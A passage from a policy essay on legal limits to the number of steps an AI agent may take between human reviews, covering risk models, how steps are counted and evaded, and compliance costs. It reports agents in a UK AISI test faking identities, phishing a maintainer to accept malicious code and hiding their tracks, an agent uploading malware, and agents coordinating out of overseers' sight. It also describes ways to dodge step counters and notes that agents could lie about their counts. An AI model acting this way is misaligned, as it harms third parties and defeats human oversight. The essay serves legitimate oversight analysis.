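The part that Anthropic adopted alone is consistent with the race objection, because a company that lets in evaluators gives up some privacy and staff time but doesn't have to slow down. Amodei reserved slowing down for the stage when competitors would do it too. He argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

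*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call by that evening, and also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

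In his follow-up on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block a model's training or release. He had concluded that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law".

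OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Under their proposal, labs would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

These proposals concern how fast companies develop more capable models, not how many steps an agent may take. The closest to a checkpoint is the wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give people time to examine a model before it helped build its successor, but the model could still take a million steps in a row on other work during that time. The proposals are not evidence that Amodei or the letter's signatories support Osogami's rule, and Anthropic has opposed laws that prescribe how people must oversee agents.

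The reasoning about competition does carry over. If a law can make rival labs wait 60 days, it can in principle make rival firms stop every 50 steps. But pacing the frontier involves only a few developers, while a step limit would apply to every company that runs an agent. Evaluators could work inside each lab to watch the developers, but nobody could place them in every company that uses a coding agent.

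### Who gains from a rule for everyone

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan imposes fixed costs that large labs can afford but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

Some of the costs of a step limit would be fixed, and others would grow with use. If the paperwork costs every firm $2 million a year, a firm that does 10 million jobs pays 20 cents per job, while a startup that does 10,000 jobs pays $200. But four hours of a reviewer's time on the database job would cost both firms about the same. Sacks's complaint would therefore apply somewhat to Osogami's scheme, in which each developer or deployer submits safety evidence to a regulator, and much less to a law that set the limit at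 50 steps.

Lawmakers could exempt small firms, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. But a small firm can run a dangerous agent, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and customize. An exemption would also let large firms avoid the limit by hiring small firms to run their agents.

David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, is suspicious of Amodei for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this suspicion. If everyone takes the same precautions, the team in front stays in front, so the leader can support a common rule at little risk to itself. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write the rule, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

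Karpf also objects to the comparison between evaluators at AI labs and supervisors at banks. He writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. In the two-firm example, even if an evaluator raises the chance of detection to 100%, a firm that faces no fine loses nothing by ignoring the limit, apart from any damage to its reputation.

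No international authority can impose the fine. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreements with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help build trust, but neither government could use it to verify that the other's agents were stopping for review.

Amodei's answer to the fear of China relies more on America's lead. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills meant to preserve that lead. This fits the version of the race model with public capabilities, in which a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. But with enmity at 1, a leader whose lead shrank from 1 to 0.5 would take only half the precautions.

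## Whether risk grows with the number of steps

The case for a step limit depends mostly on whether an agent becomes more dangerous the longer it works without review. If it doesn't, firms would pay for reviews that did little to protect the public, whatever rivals did.

Osogami writes that the length of a sequence is "not a direct proxy for risk", but that a longer sequence can do more good or more harm, so "the space of dangerous sequences grows with length". He expects the link between length and risk to matter most when agents have no other safeguards.

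The number of harmful sequences grows with the number of steps, but so does the number of harmless ones. If harm is permanent, the harmful share can't fall as sequences get longer, because a sequence that has done harm stays harmful whatever the agent does next. If the agent can repair the harm, the share can fall. For example, an agent might leave a customer's record half moved if it stops after 20 steps, but finish the job if it takes 30. In either case, a regulator can't work out from this share how likely an agent is to choose a harmful sequence.

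### The same risk at every step

The simplest model gives each step the same chance h of a serious error, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in T steps is then

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If h is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1% at 10 steps, 9.5% at 100 and 63% at 1,000. For the 2,000-step database job it is 86%.

Risk grows with length here only because a longer job has more steps, each carrying the same risk. Ten jobs of 100 steps are therefore as likely to produce an error as one job of 1,000. With a limit of 50 steps, the chance of an error in any one stretch is only 4.9%, but the database job has 40 stretches, so the chance of at least one error across the whole job is still 86% unless the reviews catch errors.

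Suppose that people can repair every error, that reviewers also check the last stretch of steps, and that they catch 39% of errors, the share of hidden faults caught in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The chance that at least one error survives then falls from 86% to 70%, or to 18% if reviewers catch 90%. Reviewing every 10 steps gives the same result as reviewing every 500, provided reviewers catch the same share of errors.

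Reviews help even less with irreversible errors. Only 39 of the 2,000 steps come straight after a review, so an agent that deletes something by mistake will usually have done it before anyone looks, unless it told the previous reviewer what it was planning.

### Harm that builds up

How often people review an agent's work starts to matter when one fault leads to others. Osogami worries about ordinary actions that gradually push the world into an unstable state, where the next ordinary action is dangerous. The swapped dates of birth are a mild version of this problem, since every record the agent writes after the fault begins is wrong.

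Suppose a fault like this is equally likely to begin at any step of the database job, and each review has a 39% chance of catching it. The table shows the average number of steps that contain the fault before a reviewer catches it or the job ends.

| Step limit | Average number of faulty steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 |
| 500 | 600 |
| 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 |

A limit of 50 steps prevents about nine-tenths of the damage, even if reviewers miss most of the problems in what they check. The figure for a limit of 10 probably overstates the benefit, because it ignores reviewer fatigue. Still, step limits prevent much more harm here than in the constant-risk model, entirely because this model assumes that harm accumulates. The usefulness of a step limit therefore depends on how much of the harm from agents accumulates in this way.

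### What agents' success rates show

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents cause harm at each step of a long job. The closest data are on how often they fail. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measured how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. It defines length as the time a person would need, so a "one-hour task" may take an agent a few minutes. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

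Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate explained METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. Under a constant rate, each agent has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, far more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

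A constant rate also implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. So agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts, given how they did on long ones.

Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord as concluding this year that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". An analysis by Hamilton (2026) also suggests a decline. It found that doubling a task's length multiplies an agent's accumulated risk of failure by between 1.5 and 1.9, whereas a constant rate would double it.

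If risk is highest at the start of a job, a review at step 50 would come after the riskiest steps, which would weaken the case for step limits.

But Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths are not enough to determine how risk changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent then completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The hourly risk appears to fall from 30% to 24% to 19%, although it stays constant within each task, because a larger share of the successes comes from the easy half as tasks get longer. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

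Running the same agent on the same task several times helps to separate the two effects. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of these sets of runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Failure therefore depends heavily on which task the agent has, and less on bad luck during the run.

Repeated runs also hint at how risk changes during a task. If a task's risk is the same in every minute, succeeding at it four times out of four is as hard as succeeding once at an equally difficult task four times as long, so the time horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means that the risk per minute rises during a task, and that doubling the task's length roughly triples the accumulated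 risk.

METR's data can support a falling failure rate or a rising one, depending on how the analyst treats differences between tasks. The calculation that gives a rising rate assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, and that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a complete one-hour task.

### Longer jobs can make every step harder

Zhao tested the last of those assumptions with two open-weight models. Each model did an artificial task, whose steps a program could check, at two lengths, one twice the other. Zhao then compared accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those steps in the longer version.

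The models were therefore less accurate before they had done any of the extra work. The largest part of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists in their instructions. For one model, the number of steps requested made little difference once the lists were the same.

If this carries over to real jobs, the size of the job matters as well as the time between reviews. An agent that stops for review at step 50 of the 2,000-step database job still has all of that job's instructions and data to handle. Splitting the job into 40 small ones, each with its own batch of records, might reduce errors even if nobody reviewed the agent's work. A step limit might encourage a company to split jobs this way, but it doesn't require it.

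Failure rates also change quickly as models improve. In the data Ord used, time horizons doubled about every seven months, so under his original model the failure rate halved in the same time. At that pace, a run of 800 steps after 28 months would be as risky as a run of 50 steps at the start. A step limit written into law would soon be out of date unless the regulator could raise it, as Osogami proposes.

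However, an agent can fail at a task without harming anyone, for example by giving up. It can also deceive someone to finish the task, and this counts as a success if the test checks only the result. Better models will fail less, but they may also be better at finding harmful ways to succeed.

### Independent agents and risky actions

Anthropic looked at risk more directly in its February study of tool calls. A Claude model scored each call from 1 to 10 on how much harm it could do if something went wrong (risk) and how independently the agent seemed to be acting (autonomy). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

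| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic checks that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

An agent that checks a server every minute takes more than 1,400 steps a day. A limit of 50 steps would stop it 28 times a day, for almost no benefit. An agent that moves reactive chemicals might cause an accident on its first step, even while following its instructions closely. These examples support Schulman's view that legal limits should depend on what an action does.

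Anthropic's scores are weaker evidence against Osogami than they appear. An agent can score high on autonomy after one step or low after a thousand, so the scores do not measure the number of steps. Because Anthropic scored each call separately, it also could not have detected a series of low-risk calls that were dangerous together, which is what Osogami fears. The company treats the scores as rough comparisons, and it often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

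The riskiest group of calls in Anthropic's examples involved hidden code for stealing access keys. It scored high on both risk (6.0) and autonomy (8.0). Anthropic thinks many calls like these came from security tests.

### A long run and a single upload

In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced something close to the gradual harm that Osogami describes. The institute gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network, left them connected to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them, and a single agent took most of the 19 in one sustained line of activity.

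That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Many of these steps, such as opening an account or posting a comment, are harmless on their own. Someone who reviewed a whole stretch of the run would have had a good chance of noticing that several supporters of the code were the same agent, but nobody did. AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity, which took place between 25 and 28 July, only when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system.

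AISI does not say how many steps the agent took. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. If each step produced two messages, one with the tool call and one with the result, an average run had about 870 steps. A limit of 50 steps between human reviews would have paused such a run 17 times.

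Another incident that The Record mentions probably needed far fewer harmful actions. Anthropic disclosed in July that one of its agents had uploaded malware to PyPI, a public registry of software packages, while mistakenly treating the upload as within its limits. Uploading a prepared file can take a single step, so a step limit would help only if a review happened to come just before it.

The two cases seem to differ mainly in the obstacle the agent faced. It took a long campaign to get past a maintainer who had to approve the code, while nobody had to approve the upload. The number of steps an agent needs to do harm therefore depends partly on how well other people protect themselves.

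The AISI test results also fit the constant-risk model poorly. If Mythos 5's 17 unsanctioned actions had been spread randomly across its 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 runs. They affected nine, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The numbers are small and the runs may have differed in length, but it looks as though one unsanctioned action made the next more likely. If so, catching the first one early would do a lot to prevent others.

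Counting each agent's steps separately would have missed part of the problem, because an agent at step 1 could continue what another had begun hundreds of steps earlier. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. Osogami would count the steps of cooperating agents together, but admits he has no solution for agents that come to cooperate by chance.

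### Whether an agent's judgement gets worse

AISI later replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out why Mythos 5 acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent at the point just before it submitted the malicious code, gave it a summary of its work, and let it continue for up to 50 turns. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

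In the runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. This is the most direct sign so far that an agent's judgement can get worse as a run gets longer. But it comes from a single scenario, which the researchers chose because the model had already behaved badly there.

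The decline happened within 50 turns, so a limit of 50 would not necessarily have prevented it. The replay also suggests that a reviewer who corrects the agent's facts and lets it carry on may not change what it does. The reviewer would have to stop the attack or take away the access it depends on.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, with up to about 200 turns per run. The models typically moved through stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code, so a reviewer would often have had several chances to step in. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 4.8 might have gone further in longer runs, because it usually ran out of working memory before it ran out of turns.

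The choice of model therefore made an enormous difference under roughly the same limit on turns. Some of that difference may not be real, since newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools' results were fabricated. But if even half of the difference is real, a single limit for every agent would be far too strict for some models and too loose for others. On this evidence, a regulator would have to set limits by model as well as by type of agent, and revise them each time a developer released a new model.

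## Whether steps can be counted and the limit enforced

A limit on steps is useless if a regulator and a company cannot agree on how many steps an agent has taken. Their counts could be far apart. In the database job, an agent that handles the 500 customer records one at a time takes four steps for each, or 2,000 in total.

| What counts as a step | How the company organizes the job | Count | Reviews with a limit of 50 |
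| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every tool call | One record at a time | 2,000 | 39 |
| Every tool call | One script that moves all the records | 2 | 0 |
| Every change to a customer record | Either of these | 500 | 9 |
| Every change, with a separate count for each agent | Ten agents with 50 records each | 50 each | 0 |
| Every change, with a new count after each restart | A new run after every 49 records | 49 at most | 0 |

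The same records move each time, so a badly drafted law could let a company avoid every review by rearranging the work. Legislators would have to decide what a single step may contain, whether reasoning counts as a step, when the count resets and whose actions it includes.

### Programs that the agent writes

Coding agents often write a short program to do a repetitive job. The script in the table takes two tool calls, one to save it and one to run it, whether it changes 500 records or 500,000. If it swaps the day and the month in dates of birth, every record will be wrong before anyone can review the first 50.

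Counting everything the script does would not work either. A computer may perform millions of operations to sort a list, and nearly all of them are harmless. The count should include only the script's changes to things that other people or systems depend on. Osogami's designated subspace, his list of the actions that count, uses roughly this test.

Extending his list to cover scripts gives a workable definition. A step is any action that can change something outside the agent's own workspace, whether the agent requests it directly or a program the agent wrote carries it out. The workspace would be a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where the agent can create and delete files without affecting anyone. Under this definition, the script takes 500 steps, so with a limit of 50 it has to stop after 50 records.

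Bulk actions are still a problem, because one database command can change 500 records and one email can go to 10,000 customers. Legislators could count each record or recipient separately, but then correcting the format of 500 phone numbers would use as many steps as deleting 500 customer records. Giving deletions more weight would fix that, but it would turn the step limit into something like Sahoo's irreversibility budget.

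Reading is also a difficult case. It changes nothing, so it would not count as a step, but the financial analyst agent could leak a client's holdings only because it had read them first. The law could leave reading out of the count but require the agent to log it, so that whoever reviews the next 50 steps can see what the agent had read before taking them.

### Reasoning and notes

Osogami sees little point in counting an agent's reasoning as steps. Counting it would also give developers a reason to make agents think less, because an agent that checked its plan before deleting records would reach the limit sooner than one that deleted them straight away.

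But Osogami wants a limit because he fears agents that plan much better than people do. An agent that reasons for an hour before taking 50 well-chosen actions may achieve far more, good or bad, than one that takes 50 actions with little planning, yet both count as 50 steps. His proposal to keep training compute as one part of the rules helps only a little, because training compute does not measure how long a finished model spends thinking.

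Many agents save notes to a memory that later sessions can use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) points out that a hostile instruction in this memory can influence future sessions. An agent could also leave a plan there for its successor. Writing such a note can look like internal reasoning, but it affects what happens after the run ends, so it should probably count as a step.

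### Restarted tasks

ETomberg391 got past OpenDevin's limit of 99 steps by refreshing the web page. An agent could do something similar by saving its progress after 49 records and having a new run start at the fiftieth. Eleven runs would finish the database job without human review.

Osogami's objection to limits on inference compute, that it is unclear where one run ends, therefore applies to his own limit as well.

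The best solution is probably to count steps across all unreviewed work instead of within each run. A new run would inherit the old count if it continued the same task, or if it used files, notes or accounts that an earlier run had produced since the last review. The run that starts at the fiftieth record would begin with a count of 49 and could change only one record before stopping. In AISI's security test, the agents that reused another agent's accounts would have inherited that agent's count.

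Taken literally, this rule would apply indefinitely. Once an agent has moved the customer records, every agent that looks up a customer is using its work, perhaps for years. The inheritance has to end somewhere, most obviously when a person reviews and accepts the finished job. That would make a final review compulsory, so the 500 changes would need ten reviews instead of nine.

A review should also reset the count only for the work the reviewer looked at. Podala Narasimha similarly proposes that each approval cover one exact tool call and expire, so an agent can't save it and use it for something else.

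### Groups of agents

A company can also stay under the limit by dividing a job among several agents. Osogami proposes counting their actions together. One agent's actions form a sequence. If that agent passes its results to a second agent and both keep working, the sequence branches into what he calls an action tree. In more complicated cases, such as when the branches feed back into each other, it becomes an action graph.

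The size of a graph is the number of countable actions in it, regardless of which agents took them. Osogami's rule for raising the limit stays the same, but applies to graphs instead of sequences. If ten agents each change 50 customer records, their graph contains 500 changes, and the group needs as many reviews as a single agent making all 500 would.

If a central controller coordinates the agents, Osogami would have it keep track of the graph. Otherwise the agents would have to tell each other what they had done. Two of them might then see a total of 49 and act at the same time, bringing the total to 51. A shared counter could prevent this by giving each agent permission before it acts.

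Someone also has to decide which agents belong to the group. If a company with 1,000 agents counted all their steps together, they would reach a limit of 50 before most of them had taken a step. If it grouped only the agents it had assigned to the same job, it would miss any that began cooperating on their own. A reasonable compromise would be to combine two agents' counts when one has given the other instructions or used the other's unreviewed work.

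That still requires somebody to notice the connection, and Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly separate agents had coordinated during an OpenAI evaluation in July. With a separate count for each agent, such a group would look like a collection of short, lawful runs. A hundred agents, each limited to 50 steps, could take 5,000 steps between them without review.

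A company could guard against this by capping the total number of steps that all its agents take in an hour, whether or not the agents seem connected. But if agents from different companies interacted on a public website, no company would see the whole graph.

Copies of an agent can also add to the risk without cooperating. Osogami gives the example of several organizations that run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing about each other. The agent's search for a solution is partly random, so running more copies makes it more likely that one will exploit a loophole and violate an important constraint. If each copy has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 100 independent copies will is 63%. Joint counting would not help, because nothing connects the copies.

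### Who would keep the count

Osogami suggests the agent could count its own actions and stop when it reaches the limit. Its developer would build the limit into its objective, so that the agent either finished in time or shut itself down. He lists how to make agents halt reliably as an open question.

This arrangement seems weakest for the agents that worry him most. An agent that would deceive its supervisors to gain control could also lie about its step count. And if a developer rewards an honest agent for finishing within 50 steps, the agent may learn to fit as much as possible into each step.

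The deployer's software is a better place to count steps, because the program that runs the agent loop already handles every tool call. Podala Narasimha describes how a company could do this on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the agent, so it doesn't rely on the agent being honest.

The agent's tool calls and its messages to other agents all go through a gateway, a separate program that checks and logs them. Each agent and each session has a limit on tool calls and another on changes within a given period. Any code the agent writes runs in a sandbox with no passwords and normally no network connection, so the script for the database job could not reach the customer records directly. The agent would have to send the changes through the gateway, where the company could count them.

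One of Podala Narasimha's examples shows how a budget can lead to human review. An agent keeps restarting a program that is failing because of a fault in a separate database, and each restart makes things worse. After a set number of attempts, the system stops the agent and passes the problem to a person.

Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the design works or how much it slows agents down. The design is evidence that a company could build a reliable counter, mostly from existing software. Some companies would have more to do than others. Google and Microsoft, for example, offer managed sandboxes on their versions of Kubernetes, while Amazon's customers have to install their own.

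The deployer would still be counting its own steps, and it would usually prefer fewer reviews. A regulator could compare the gateway's log with records kept elsewhere. If the log shows 450 changes to customer records and the database's history shows 500, 50 changes bypassed the counter. The same check would work well for payments, since the bank keeps its own list, but not for actions that leave no record outside the company.

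The model's supplier is more independent of the deployer, and it receives a request every time the agent needs its next action. However, Anthropic writes that it has no reliable way to group separate public API requests into sessions. The customer's program runs the agent's loop, and Anthropic has limited knowledge of how that program works.

Even if Anthropic linked the requests, it couldn't see whether someone at the customer's company had reviewed the work, so it wouldn't know when to reset the count.

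A law could require customers to put a task number on every request. That would help with honest customers, but a dishonest one could change the number just before reaching the limit, or alternate between two suppliers so that each saw only half the job. Anthropic wants AI companies to work together on ways to link requests without invading customers' privacy.

The developer of an open-weight model can't count an agent's steps when users run the model on their own machines. No requests go back to the developer, who doesn't see the tool calls and may not even know that a user has the model. The user also controls the program that runs the agent's loop and can delete the step counter.

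Osogami concedes that his approach can't stop malicious people from exploiting technical loopholes, and would rely on penalties for developers and deployers who break the rules. But a penalty deters people only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than they gain, and someone who runs an agent at home is very unlikely to be caught. A step limit looks enforceable for companies that keep proper logs and can expect an audit, but it would do much less to stop the people most determined to avoid it.

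### Similar rules for weapons and truck drivers

No law or official guidance now in force appears to set a maximum number of steps an AI agent may take without human review. The EU's rule on automated trading leaves the number to each firm, and the US bills on AI agents do not seem to include one. A technical standard or guidance for one industry could still contain such a limit, and ruling that out would require a full check of the rules in Singapore, China, the EU and the UK.

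Two American rules that work in a similar way, one on autonomous weapons and the other on truck drivers' hours, offer some indirect evidence. The comparison is only an analogy, since neither rule was written with language model agents in mind.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will finish an attack within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. This checkpoint is based on time and place instead of steps. The clause doesn't specify any minutes or miles, so the limits can vary with the mission.

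The original 2012 policy limited only time. According to Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, the 2023 version added a limit on area and left room for other constraints. It also softened the requirement, which had been to "ensure" that weapons met the condition.

A step limit might need a second measure, such as time. Time is easier to verify than steps, but ten agents can do ten times as much as one in the same ten minutes. A law could require a review after 50 steps or ten minutes, whichever came first. It could also limit which systems the agent may change by listing them.

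The department has disclosed little about how it applies the weapons directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. The directive may also have changed since President Trump ordered the department on 5 June 2026 to update it within 90 days, but no revised text appears to be public. The 2023 version excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover a coding agent, even one used by the Pentagon.

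The evidence about trucks is much better. US law limits how long truck drivers may work, and many drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017, the government began requiring electronic logging devices in nearly all large trucks. It had estimated that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested whether it did by comparing small trucking companies with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. Their data covered January 2017 to September 2018 and included four million roadside inspections and all the crashes that federal rules require states to record.

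Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on hours after the rule took effect, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But they had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small companies did not fall, and may have risen.

The three researchers give a likely explanation in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article about an earlier version of their analysis. Most of the drivers earn more if they deliver more, so those who could no longer work illegal hours had a reason to drive faster. The article also shows that violations fell as enforcement became stricter. Inspectors found deliberate violations of the limits on hours in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers before the rule, 8.0% when it took effect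 and 6.0% once penalties increased in April 2018. The rate then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to inspections being rare.

Accidents rose by 11.6% among independent drivers and by 9% among companies with two to 20 trucks, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. More freight could explain part of the rise in these raw counts, but the researchers still found no improvement among small companies compared with large ones after accounting for freight volumes.

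Counting an agent's steps is harder than logging a truck driver's hours in at least one way, because many copies of an agent can run at once. But as with limits on driving hours, a company whose agents have to stop every 50 steps will want them to get more done between stops, with larger scripts, bigger batches and bulk changes. If the law counted tool calls, the company could comply while each step became more dangerous.

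Counting changes instead of tool calls would remove much of that incentive, and a ceiling on single actions would remove some of the rest. A regulator would also need to track how often agents lost records or sent wrong payments, because step counts could improve while the harm stayed the same or grew.

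## What a limit would cost the firms that comply

A limit of 50 steps would probably have been a very small burden for most firms using agents in 2025, because their agents already stopped for a person much sooner. That would weaken the race objection, which depends on stops for review being a large burden.

The best evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). *Measuring Agents in Production* draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. The survey ran from 28 July to 29 October 2025 and produced 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot, 60 of which answered the question about steps. Of those 60 agents, 68% (about 41) took at most 10 steps before a human intervened, and 47% (about 28) took fewer than five.

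Developers told the interviewers that they kept these numbers low because the problems were complex, agents planned differently from one run to the next, and long runs were too slow. Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox. No law required any of this, so many firms evidently thought that short runs were good for business.

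The sample is small, at 60 agents, and the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. "Human intervention" is also a looser test than review, because a customer who types a follow-up question has intervened without checking the agent's work. About 40% of the deployed agents served outside customers. If only a trained reviewer could reset the step count, five 10-step requests on the same task would reach a limit of 50.

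No later survey seems to have covered the same question. The closest is a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. It found that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make, according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026).

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has newer figures for coding, from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, or roughly 40 actions, so it would have ended before reaching a limit of 50 even if none of the prompts counted as a review. A limit of 10 would have interrupted experts more than novices, since a typical expert's prompt led to 12 actions and a novice's to five. But these figures leave out agents that run without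 anyone at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of use.

### Agents that work through the night

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, or nine steps at five seconds each. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of work.

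Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives figures for spring 2026, also from Claude Code. The median turn lasted one minute, the 95th percentile was eight minutes, and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. The data come from a different group of users, so they don't prove that runs doubled in length again. Some of the time was idle. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. A step limit would barely affect that agent, but a time limit would stop it repeatedly.

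Jellyfish Research also counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The longest 0.1% of turns produced 11 times as many merged pull requests per turn as the shortest 90%. But they took at least 94 minutes each, while the shortest 90% took less than eight. The longest turns therefore seem to produce no more per minute. Their advantage is that nobody has to supervise them. Because they are so rare, they accounted for only about 1% of merged pull requests.

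That share may have grown since. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its alternative to approval prompts, the default for many Claude Code users. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

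At five seconds a step, that run would have contained 5,040 steps. A limit of 50 would have stopped the agent at about 10:04 p.m., and a limit of 500 at about 10:42 p.m. Unless Nuro employed someone to review at night, the agent would then have waited until morning. The agent probably took steps more slowly than this, because Nuro's research agents run experiments, and waiting for an experiment takes time but few steps.

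Some projects last for days. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes coding agents that built a first-person shooter game through more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the only human input on the mathematics was occasional instructions about what to prove next.

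An agent that took a step every five seconds for 11 days would take about 190,000 steps. If a person had to review its work every 50 steps, and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 317 hours. Two dozen such agents would need 7,600 hours of review, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. The reviewers would also have added little to the check on whether the proof was correct, since a proof checker had to accept it anyway.

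The law's definition of a step could remove nearly all of that burden. If the law counted only changes outside the agents' workspace, and treated their shared platform as part of that workspace, the whole proof might have used very few steps.

### What the reviews would cost

The 2,000-step database job takes 2.8 hours if the agent never stops. In this example, each review takes five minutes, and the last column adds a 30-minute wait for a reviewer each time.

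| Step limit | Reviews | Reviewer's time | Time to finish without waiting | Time to finish with waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
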